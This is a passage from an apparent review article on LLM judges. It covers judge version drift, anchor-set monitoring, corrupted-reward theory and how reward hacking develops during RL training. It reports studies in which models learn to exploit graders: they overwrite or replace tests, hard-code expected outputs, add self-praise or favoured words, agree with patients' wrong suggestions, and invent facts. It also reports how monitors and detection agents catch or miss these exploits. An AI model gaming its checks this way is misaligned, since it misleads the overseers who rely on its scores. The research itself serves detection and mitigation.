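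Replacing the judge on purpose creates the same difficulty. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) calls it "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". The new judge may be more capable, have different biases or fail on a different part of the benchmark, or the software may read its output differently. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

Researchers can easily blame the judge too soon when results change. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) had an agent choose between answering styles according to GPT-4o's verdicts, and measured how far habits learned on one kind of task changed its behaviour on another. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly 0 in each of eight runs in June under the same version name. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible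 explanation. But the requests went through a reseller, and the effect returned in all ten runs that Liu made through a different service on 27 June. A temporary fault at the reseller or in the software would fit these results at least as well. Sending a few dozen saved comparisons to GPT-4o in both months would have shown whether its verdicts had changed, but not whether OpenAI or the reseller was responsible.

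### Learning about a situation from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues say the problem arises because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. The faulty sensor in the shower is the robot's only source of information about the shower, so the robot has nothing to check it against.

Their alternative is decoupled feedback. In state s, the agent receives a pair

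⟨s′, R̂ₛ(s′)⟩,

where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward of s′ as reported in s. If s offers no information about s′, the report is blank. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report about another state is blank.

Whether a report is corrupt now depends on where the agent receives it, whichever state it describes. Suppose the robot receives reports about both rooms in each room, and at most one room corrupts the reports received there. If the reports in both rooms give the shower a value of 0 and the kitchen a value of 1, the robot can believe them, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt. If the reports differ between rooms, the robot can't tell which to believe. With a third room, it could trust the majority.

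The general theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that at most q states are corrupt. The agent can then learn every true reward in a finite expected time if each state s′ meets at least one of two conditions:

- a state known to be uncorrupted gives reports about s′, or
- more than 2q states give reports about s′.

With 2q + 1 reports, at most q are false and at least q + 1 are true. The true ones all agree, so the majority is right.

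The theorem needs the limit on q because, if every state gave the same false report, the agent would observe the same thing as it would with no corruption. The theorem suits sensor faults better than errors of judgement. A supervisor who wrongly believes that the shower is useful will say so in every room, so asking in more rooms won't help. Everitt and colleagues accept that such errors probably need different assumptions. For a developer with one doubtful judge, repeated calls to that judge are therefore a poor substitute for a few careful labels from outside.

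### How an anchor set assigns blame

Li's *Who Drifted* uses outside labels to monitor a deployed chatbot. When the judge's scores fall, the team needs to know whether the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become harsher.

Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an anchor set, which consists of old answers with human labels between 0 and 1. The original judge scores all of them once. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. If y is its score and h the human label, the gap statistic is

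g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose people gave an anchor 0.75 and the original judge gave it 0.70. The gap is 0.475. If a new version gives the same answer 0.76, the gap rises to 0.505. The baseline is the original judge's average gap, so a constant disagreement with the human labels raises no alarm. The anchors can therefore reveal that a judge has changed, but not that it was wrong from the start.

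Two sets of e-processes run side by side, and the main set monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every new answer, and a strong judge scores a sample to correct the cheap one. For each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, a separate process tests whether the average has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. The separation matters because a single process for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one of them.

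The anchor monitor runs two bets on the gap for each quality, one in each direction, so five qualities require ten bets. To keep the overall false-alarm risk at 10%, each bet raises an alarm only when its wealth reaches 100.

Li combines the two monitors using a guard window of W items:

- The verdict is "none" if neither monitor raises an alarm.
- The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off first, goes off alone, or follows the main alarm within W items.
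- The verdict is "system" if the main alarm goes off and no anchor alarm has come by the end of the guard window.

A worse product does not affect the anchors, because the old answers and their labels stay the same. If only the product changes, the chance of a "judge" verdict is therefore at most 10%, however wide the window.

A harsher judge, by contrast, affects both monitors. It lowers the scores of new answers too, so the main monitor may blame the product before enough anchor evidence has built up. If τ_sys and τ_anc are the times of the two alarms, then

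P(blaming the product when the judge changed) = P(τ_sys + W < τ_anc).

The anchor monitor must therefore detect a change in the judge before the main monitor does, or at most W items later. A team that makes its main monitor more sensitive without rescoring anchors more often will mistake more of the judge's changes for changes in the product. Widening the window reduces these errors, but the team then waits longer to confirm a real decline.

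### Results for two changes of judge

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a collection of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change occurred at item 300. Li ran 60 random versions of every condition. The original strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One change replaced this judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores on almost every quality. Li calls this a silent version bump, but moving from Google's Pro line to its cheaper Flash line is a larger step than a routine update. The other change kept the original model but used a stricter prompt that told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

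| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Version change detected, 50 anchors, one rescored every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Version change detected, 150 anchors, one every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| Version change detected, 200 anchors, one every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge, W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge, W = 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
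| Stricter prompt blamed on the judge, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution than the version change. Li never saw the version change blamed on the product, but, as Li acknowledges, the main monitor responds only to falling scores, so a change that made the judge more lenient could hardly have triggered it.

In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. That is sensible, since the team has to repair the judge first. But a team that stopped at the verdict would miss a real decline in 53 of those 60 HelpSteer2 runs.

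Using too few anchors can do worse than delay the alarm, because the method can attribute a change in the judge to the product. In tests where the only change was an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores, the method made this error in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR when it used 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items. With 200 anchors and one rescoring every 5 items, it made the error in none of the HelpSteer2 runs and 5 of the TL;DR runs. The larger setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

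In Li's comparison with older detectors, described earlier, the rolling z-test not only raised many false alarms on unchanged streams but also raised its alarm before the change had happened in 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs. Calibrated Page-Hinkley detected the HelpSteer2 version change no more often than it raised false alarms (8% in both cases), so there is no evidence that it responded to the change. The e-process scores 97% in this comparison instead of 60 out of 60, apparently because two of its alarms also came too early.

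Evidence from essay grading suggests that small anchor sets can be enough to detect large changes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Portuguese school essays. Each change of model shifted the average score, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift takes about 100 essays. These figures are for a single comparison of two known versions, which is easier than monitoring a stream for a change at an unknown time.

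The largest shift came between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A school that switched between them would have seen its pupils' marks fall by 133 points although their writing was no worse. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to about 0.1 points on average. However, a team needs to save the old scores in advance. One provider withdrew a model partway through Sunkavalli's study, and after that nobody could have rescored the essays with it through that service.

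### A judge that drifts slowly

All of Li's changes were sudden. The anchor baseline is fixed, so it would not shift with a gradual change as a moving average does, but detecting such a change would take longer.

A rough calculation suggests that the method would usually miss a judge that drifted evenly and reached the same deviation as the version change only at the end of the 1,200 items. On HelpSteer2, the alarm for the version change came a median of 498 items after the change, or about 100 rescored anchors. Log wealth had to reach ln 100, which is 4.6, so each anchor contributed about 0.046, and all 180 rescorings after item 300 would contribute about 8. Evidence grows with the square of the deviation, so the even drift would produce a third of that total, about 2.8, which is less than the 4.6 needed for an alarm.

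A gradual change might make attribution easier, though. The main monitor doesn't count the first 0.05 of any fall, while the anchor monitor counts every deviation from its baseline. If a judge slowly became harsher, evidence would start to accumulate in the anchor monitor first. Testing this would require only a gradual version of Li's artificial shift.

### The same average from a different judge

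Li's anchor monitor detects changes in the average gap, but a judge's scores can change a lot while that average stays almost the same. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 fell by only 0.008, but the two judges gave the same correctness score to just 70% of the answers.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a new version can differ from an old one. They write the score of version v as

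sᵥ(x) = gᵥ(wᵥ · z(x) + bᵥ),

where z(x) lists the judge's impressions of x on criteria such as soundness and novelty, wᵥ holds the weights of these criteria, bᵥ is an offset, and gᵥ turns the result into a score. A new offset moves the origin of the scale. New weights can change the order of the answers. A flatter gᵥ reduces resolution, so different answers get the same score. The last column of the table follows from the GRPO formula for advantages.

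| What changes | Effect on scores | Effect on group-normalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | all scores shift together | almost none, except near the ends of the scale |
| Order | some answers overtake others | training favours different answers |
| Resolution | most answers get the same score | little left to learn from |

A monitor that tracks the average is therefore best at detecting the change that matters least to this kind of training. The average matters more to Li's intended users, who compare a product's scores over time.

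Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open models on proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 was also more lenient on average than version 3.1, but it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong.

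The Gemma pair shows how much the measured change depends on the choice of anchors. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the 48 anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on 220 other proposals, a difference that could be chance. It was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average change depended on the mix of weak and strong proposals. Anchors can also understate a change, as when GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on the wider pool.

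Zhang and Yang propose three checks on the anchors, which together take about 200 calls to the judge. If the scores have collapsed, they would reject the judge. If not, but the order of the anchors has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, they would rescore old items. If only the average has shifted, they would recalibrate. They set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried the rule on two new pairs of commercial models. Both pairs needed only recalibration, so the checks for collapse and reordering still need an independent test.

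### An unchanged grader under exploitation

The grader's scores on the anchors can stay the same while its training scores stop reflecting quality. This happens when the grader hasn't changed but the model has learned to exploit one of its flaws.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems, with a frozen language model as the judge and only source of reward. A separate program compared the answers with the answer key, but the model being trained never received its results. Before training, the six judges that the team measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) of 0.93 to 0.99 on the model's own answers. Yet in 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to give answers that had no mathematical content but that the judge accepted as correct.

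High accuracy offered little protection. The model exploited the more accurate of two closely related judges in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one run. Accuracy is an average over ordinary answers, so it doesn't measure how a judge handles the unusual answers that fooled these two.

Lyu and colleagues made these exploits much more likely by planting examples in an earlier round of fine-tuning, because the untreated model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. In the control runs without planted examples, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a model tries an exploit, but gives little evidence of how often models would find one unaided.

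An anchor set of ordinary answers from before training would have given no warning, because the judges' weights and instructions never changed. Under Li's rule, the verdict would have been "none", because the main monitor doesn't test for rising scores. If it had also tested for them, the verdict would have been "system". That would have been correct, since the model had changed, but a team could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

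In the earlier formula for average corruption, anchors reveal changes in c(s), the corruption in situation s, if the anchor set covers that situation. Exploitation raises dₜ(s), the share of time the model spends in situation s, for situations where the grader is already wrong, but it doesn't change c(s). The bias in OpenAI's Nerdy reward may also have been constant, so frozen anchors might not have revealed the goblins either.

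Separating these cases takes fresh labels on the model's new answers as well as old anchors.

| What happened | Training score | Grader's scores on old anchors | Gap between the grader and fresh expert labels on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | rises | unchanged | unchanged |
| The grader became more lenient | rises | rise | grows |
| The model exploits an unchanged grader | rises | unchanged | grows |

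A grader that has changed only on topics missing from the anchor set would produce the same pattern as exploitation. If the team can still run the original grader, rescoring some of the new answers with it would tell the two apart.

Steady anchor scores don't prove that a judge responds to quality, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would also have perfectly steady anchor scores. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures how well judges keep their verdict after edits that shouldn't affect it (steadiness) and how well they change it after small edits that should (responsiveness). When the paper set judges to be highly steady, they scored 0.945 out of 1 for steadiness but only 0.319 for responsiveness.

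Adding known exploits to the anchor set also shows, before training, how often the grader accepts each one. Lyu and colleagues multiplied this rate by how often the starting model produced the exploit. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the exploit with the highest product spread first. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit to spread in only 6 of those runs. Someone still has to think of the exploit in advance.

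### Keeping the reference current

Human labels can also go out of date. Suppose an anchor is a question about who leads a country, and the answer labelled correct is the one that was true in January. After an election, a judge with newer knowledge will correctly reject that answer, which may set off the anchor alarm. Li therefore recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) similarly recommends regularly repeating the comparison with human judgements for judges that rate search results, because providers can update or retire these judges without notice.

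Refreshing the anchors can bring back the problem of the moving baseline, however. Suppose a judge becomes more lenient by 0.01 a month, and the team replaces all its anchors every month and recalculates the baseline with the current judge. The monitor never measures a change of more than 0.01, even though the judge moves by 0.12 over a year. A team can avoid this by replacing a few anchors at a time and continuing to compare the judge's current gap to human labels with the original gap.

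Fresh expert audits cover new behaviour better because they sample what the model writes now. If an exploit appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 1%, the same chance requires a sample of 299. The experts must also recognise the exploit. In mathematics, comparing answers with a key can replace much of this judgement, and Lyu and colleagues' program agreed with a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 answers. Essays and medical advice have no such key, and a convincing false answer may deceive the expert too.

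A second judge is cheaper, but it helps only if it does not share the first judge's flaws. Three of Lyu and colleagues' seven judges accepted two particular empty answers on 13% to 86% of problems, depending on the judge and the answer. A team that used one of these three to check another would miss many exploits. A fourth judge accepted each of the 14 tested patterns on at most 0.4% of problems and would have made a much better check. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote has the same problem, because q must count every judge that shares the flaw.

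The second judge must also stay out of training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes an auditor that controls the reward from a frozen reward model while another model tries to exploit it. This may block many exploits, but once the auditor affects the reward, training also favours answers that get past it, and the team needs another reference to check whether that has happened.

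Some teams can rule out a changed grader without any anchors. A developer who runs an open model on its own machines can keep the weights, instructions and software fixed, as Zhang and Yang did with the weights of their open judges. A test suite under version control offers the same assurance. A reliable record of the grader can replace the anchors in these cases, so the claim that an outside reference is necessary is too strong for this part of the problem. But the developer still needs labels on new answers to determine whether a higher score from that grader reflects better answers or exploitation, which the record cannot show.

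## Does reward hacking arrive suddenly or gradually?

When a model learns to exploit an unchanged grader, the corruption in its training scores grows as fast as the exploit spreads through its answers. Early research found both smooth and abrupt changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained language models against a learned reward model. True quality, as measured by a second reward model, followed a smooth curve that rose, levelled off and then declined. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found abrupt transitions in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), with agents above a certain capability level behaving differently and earning much less true reward.

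These results are compatible because the smooth curves appear as optimisation increases, while the abrupt transitions appear as agents become more capable. Newer studies provide more direct evidence by recording the share of a model's answers that hack the reward at each training step.

### One process that looks like both

Suppose a share p of a model's answers hack the reward, and each training step raises that share by

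s · p(1 − p),

where s is a constant. Growth is slow while hacks are rare, because training has few of them to reinforce, and slow again near the end, because few other answers remain to replace. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by about s at every step. With s = 0.1, which is close to the factor of 1.1 per round in the earlier sycophancy example, a hack that starts in 0.1% of answers spreads like this:

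| Share of answers that hack | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 23 | 47 | 69 | 91 | 115 |

The share takes about 23 steps to go from 0.1% to 1%, 46 to go from 1% to 50% and another 46 to reach 99%. A chart of the log-odds shows a straight line. On an ordinary chart of a 400-step run, the share stays close to zero for 40 steps and then appears to jump, although the process did not change at that point.

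A team can easily miss the early stage of reward hacking. If it inspects 64 answers at a single step, it has about a 6% chance of finding a hack when 0.1% of answers are hacks, and a 47% chance when 1% are. Inspecting 64 answers at every step would turn up about six hacks before the share reached 1%. Inspecting 64 only at steps 0, 10 and 20 would give the team about an even chance of finding one. These figures assume that the team recognises a hack when it reads one.

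The constant s is a simplification that assumes a single hack with a steady advantage and prompts that all behave alike. Under GRPO, the advantage changes with p. In a toy model with one adjustable log-odds, where only hacks earn a reward, the average increase in log-odds per step is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.03 at a hack share of 0.1%, 0.1 at 1% and 0.5 at 50%. If the rise from 1% to 50% still took 46 steps, the rise from 0.1% to 1% would take about 100 steps instead of 23. The period when hacks are rare would be longer, and the later rise would look even more like a jump.

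### A judge with a planted bias

To measure this growth, researchers need to know which part of each score is corrupt. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, arranged this with two judges. One judge scores an answer against a rubric. The other returns b = 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and b = 0 if it doesn't. The model trains on

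training score = clean score + 0.5 · b.

The team planted four biases: lexical (favoured words, such as "empower"), tone (warm closing phrases), self-praise (claims that the answer meets the requirements) and format (a rigid three-part structure). They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one bias at a time on either instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct or medical questions from HealthBench, giving eight settings.

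Hacking appeared in six of them, but not with the tone bias on instructions or the format bias on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suggest those features were too rare for the model to discover in time, but they didn't train it for longer to check.

They define onset using two signals, each averaged over five steps. The first is the average gap between the training score and the clean score. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of answers earn it. The second is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. The team paired each of three gap thresholds (0.08 to 0.12) with each of four share thresholds (15% to 30%) and, for each of the 12 pairs, found the first step at which both signals met their thresholds. The onset is the most common of these 12 steps, and the earliest and latest form an interval.

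| Tasks and bias | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

A hack that appears late can still rise quickly. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear, but its onset falls within a 14-step range across all 12 definitions. The format hack appeared earlier, but its range is 142 steps wide.

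In every run except the format one, the feature became at least 40% more common (apparently in percentage points) within 100 steps of onset. In the medical lexical run, the share of top-scoring answers with the feature rose from 20% to 40% in 10 steps and from 40% to 60% in another 8. Its log-odds rose almost linearly, with s at about 0.10. In the format run, the share took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, so s was about 0.004.

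The bonus helps answers with the feature get into the top-scoring group, so these shares overstate how common the feature was overall. If the bonus always multiplies the odds by the same factor, it shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount and doesn't change the slopes.

The rise from 20% to 50% would take 14 steps at the lexical rate and roughly 350 at the format rate. Using a 50% threshold instead of a 20% one therefore makes little difference to the measured onset of a sudden rise, but it can delay the measured onset of a gradual rise by most of a training run.

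### What set the date and the speed

Wang and colleagues link the slow rise of the format hack to the difficulty of writing in that format. When they told Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical bias, 98.67% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single slow run. It's also not obvious why a model that can produce a format two thirds of the time on request would learn it 26 times more slowly. The slow rise didn't make the hack less harmful on a test of instruction following, where the models with the format and lexical hacks both scored 27.3, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without a planted bias.

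When reward hacking starts seems to depend on whether good answers already contain the feature more often than poor ones. The odds ratio in the table measures this over the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a good answer (clean score above 0.5) contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor answer does. For example, if 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. Training for quality then discourages the self-praise that the bonus rewards.

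Within each set of tasks, runs with lower ratios always had later onsets, but each set has only three runs. The pattern doesn't hold between sets. When the team repeated the medical lexical run and the instruction format run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the lexical run had the lower ratio both times, yet it reached onset 183 and 192 steps sooner. The ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is at the start, which could matter just as much.

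A larger bonus made the lexical hack take off sooner but had less effect on how fast it grew afterwards. Its share reached 20% at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5 and at step 80 with 1.0. Going from 20% to 60% then took 29, 18 and 20 steps, respectively. For the format hack, the rise from 20% to 30% took about 140 steps whatever the bonus. GRPO may explain this, because it divides by the spread of the rewards, which a larger bonus also widens.

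The official onset of the format run moved from step 316 with the smallest bonus to step 262 with the largest. Part of that shift probably comes from how onset is defined. With a bonus of 0.3, 33% of answers must earn it to produce a gap of 0.1, but with a bonus of 1.0, only 10% must.

### Dating a hack from the training log

Nobody has the clean score outside such an experiment. Wang and colleagues therefore built a language-model agent that tries to find when reward hacking began from the prompts, rubrics, answers and training scores at each step, which a developer would normally have. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a possible exploit, counts how often it occurs at steps in between, and then narrows down when it started.

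The best version of the agent missed the six reference onsets by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, though the agent's estimate for that run, step 383, still fell inside the interval. The average error on the other five runs was under 8 steps. A general coding agent with the same underlying model missed the onsets by a total of 198 steps.

Two simpler monitors examined three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. Both failed to raise an alarm in any of the three medical runs. An invitation to "feel free" to ask more questions looks normal in a single medical answer. It looks suspicious only if the phrase is rare at first and later ends most answers.

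Comparing only the first and last checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of a run shows that something changed, but not when. In an exploratory trial with a different model, the agent looked mainly at those two checkpoints and put the onset of the instruction lexical hack at step 631, when the reference onset was step 116.

The agent worked on the logs of finished runs, so these tests measured how well it dates a hack afterwards, not how soon it would flag one during training. They also didn't check for false alarms, because every run contained a hack. The evaluation left out the two settings where no hacking appeared, which would have allowed that check.

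### Why the starting rate is a poor forecast

A developer would prefer to know when reward hacking will start before paying for a training run. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In most runs the model could hack by overwriting the tests. In 20 runs it could instead write code that worked only on the examples in the prompt. The study defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

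One might expect a model that hacks more often before training to reach that point sooner. Deng and colleagues found that this isn't always true, and the log-odds line helps to explain why. If the starting share is p₀, then

steps to onset = ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / s.

A model that hacks 0.1% of the time at the start needs 69 steps if s = 0.1, but one that starts at 1% needs 92 steps if s = 0.05. The value of s depends on the training recipe. With the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of answers per prompt changed the onset.

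A count of suspicious answers can also point to the wrong behaviour. When the examples in the prompt were the loophole, most answers that passed only those examples were ordinary wrong programs. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate training.

When hacking starts also depends on chance. If a hack occurs once in 10,000 answers and each step samples 256, the first hack appears after about 39 steps on average, but in one run in ten it takes about 90 steps or more. With 1,024 answers per step, the average falls to about 10 steps, which fits the study's finding that sampling more answers per prompt can make hacking start earlier. The average over ten runs can rise gradually even if every run jumped, as with the 100 raters who changed on different days.

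Deng and colleagues built a simulator to handle these influences together. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities and updates the log-odds. If Δ is the change in log-odds since the start of training, the update is, apart from a smoothing term,

new Δ = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb,

where η depends on the learning rate, and A and b depend on the answers in the batch. A strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened. The term b adds a new push, and through it a successful hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. With A = 0 and a constant b, the log-odds rise in a straight line, as in the simple calculation.

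The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onsets for eight recipes with the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. One recipe had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached 50%, in which case the study counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

For comparison, the team used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of hacking in five others. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, so a developer who has run a recipe several times still has only a rough idea of when the next run will start hacking.

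The team also used the simulator to choose the order of the problems. With four orders chosen this way, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later, on average, than with four ordinary ones. The method needs earlier runs with the same loophole and a program that recognises the hack, so it can predict when a known exploit will take over but not whether the model will find an unknown one.

### Competition from honest answers

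In these coding environments, a hack earns the same reward as a correct program. On problems the model can't solve, a hack is the only way to earn the full reward. Hacks also spread easily, because code that overwrites the tests works on almost any problem, while a correct solution usually solves only one.

GRPO makes this advantage largest when honest answers fail. If a share q of the answers in a group earn the full reward and the rest all earn the same lower one, each successful answer gets an advantage of

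√((1 − q)/q).

A hack that is the only success among 16 answers has an advantage of 3.9. The advantage falls to 1.5 if four honest answers also succeed, and to 0.5 if twelve do.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors, reports the same problem. When a small model could not write working code, answers that copied or wrapped the reference program were probably the only ones that earned a positive reward, and training reinforced them disproportionately. The team switched to a stronger model, but it still found a subtler hack, optimising the simple operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones unchanged.

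Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, directly tested how problem difficulty affects reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests, and counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers. Without a monitor, every run ended up hacking on problems the model initially solved 20% of the time, compared with 60% of runs on problems it initially solved 49% of the time. Across runs with and without monitors, hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier problems.

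The team then extended the runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the hacking rates hardly changed. If honest answers only slowed the hack down, more runs should have switched to hacking during the extra 400 steps. Honest success therefore appears to keep s at or below zero in some runs.

This finding is compatible with a result from Deng and colleagues, whose runs reached onset sooner than many others when they started with the easiest problems. An easy-first order keeps the overall difficulty the same and leaves the hard problems for later, where few honest answers succeed and a hack has little competition.

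The hacking share can also fall before it rises. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code. The models tried this in many answers from the first step, but they usually wrote new tests that their own solutions failed. After about 10 steps they mostly returned to honest attempts, which often failed too. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that could not fail, and hacking became dominant. The pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

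In log-odds terms, s was negative while the hacks failed and positive once they worked. A chart of successful hacks would show them appearing suddenly after step 25, but anyone tracking attempts would have had a warning at step 1. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the hacking returned, which is good evidence that honest successes had been suppressing it.

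Greater capability can increase or reduce hacking. A stronger model can carry out exploits that a weaker one can't, as in the abrupt transitions of 2022, but it also earns more reward without hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and found that generally more capable models tended to have smaller gaps between the two. This is evidence against assuming that each gain in capability brings more hacking, but *SpecBench* compared finished models, so it doesn't show how quickly hacking develops during training.

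### Hacks that come in degrees

Flattery and inaccuracy can increase in small steps, whereas a program either overwrites its tests or doesn't. Wong and colleagues built two environments with hacks that can grow gradually. In one, a medical chatbot earns full reward for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the other, a model writes short biographies and earns reward for both the number of facts and their accuracy, so it can gain by inventing some.

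Hacking was reportedly learned progressively in both the chatbot and biography environments. The chatbot already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, so training had examples to reinforce from the start. A biography can gain one doubtful fact at a time, and each addition may earn a little more reward. Both environments also differ from the coding environment in their tasks and rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate what made the growth gradual.

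The team made a closer comparison in the coding environment by giving partial credit for each test passed. After the first hack, it then took longer for hacks to outnumber correct answers. The first 50 hacks also received a smaller average advantage, probably because partly correct answers now earned some reward. But the overall delay in onset was not statistically significant, and the final hacking rates were almost the same.

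Partial credit can also show gradual changes that a count of hacks misses. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and checked the answers with a complete set. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The share of hacks rose to about 0.65 over the final 60 steps.

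Before that rise, answers that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones became more common. The study counts an answer as a hack only if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. If a model's typical score on the complete tests falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.05, its answers count as hacks only at the last stage. The threshold can therefore make part of a gradual decline in scores look like a later, steeper rise in hacking.

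Beigi and colleagues also questioned the model at successive checkpoints. They showed it a solution and asked whether the solution was correct, whether the training tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit a gap in those tests. Two other language models rated the replies. The ratings rose first for the question about correctness, then for the one about the tests, and last for the one about exploiting them, but all three rose before hacking became frequent. Checkpoints with few hacks but high ratings tended to come before heavy hacking. If a model answers such questions candidly, these ratings could give an earlier warning than counting hacks.

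### Conditions for a jump or a ramp

Whether hacking looks sudden depends on how rare it is at the start, how large s becomes and how people measure it.

| | A jump is more likely if | A ramp is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the hack | it either works or fails | it comes in degrees |
| Ease of producing it | the model can do it reliably | the model often fails even on request |
| Rate before training | close to zero | already noticeable |
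| Honest answers | they rarely earn the reward | they often earn the reward |
| Measurement | one run, with a strict threshold for a hack | an average over runs or over several hacks |

The evidence is strongest for the role of honest answers, because Wong and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems and Wu and Tang varied how many correct answers counted. Enough honest success may prevent the takeover. The evidence on how easy a hack is to produce comes from one format run. All of these experiments used fairly small models and a few hundred training steps, so they provide little evidence about a habit such as OpenAI's goblins, which grew over several releases.

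If a team already knows how to count an exploit, the slope of its log-odds, s, can distinguish a sudden rise from a gradual one before hacking becomes common. At s = 0.1, the exploit's share doubles from 1% to 2% in about 7 steps and would reach 50% about 39 steps later. At s = 0.004, the doubling takes about 175 steps, and reaching 50% would take nearly 1,000 more. The forecast fails if s changes, as it did when Wu and Tang's models found a version of the hack that worked.

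## Do human preference labels drift, and would anyone notice?

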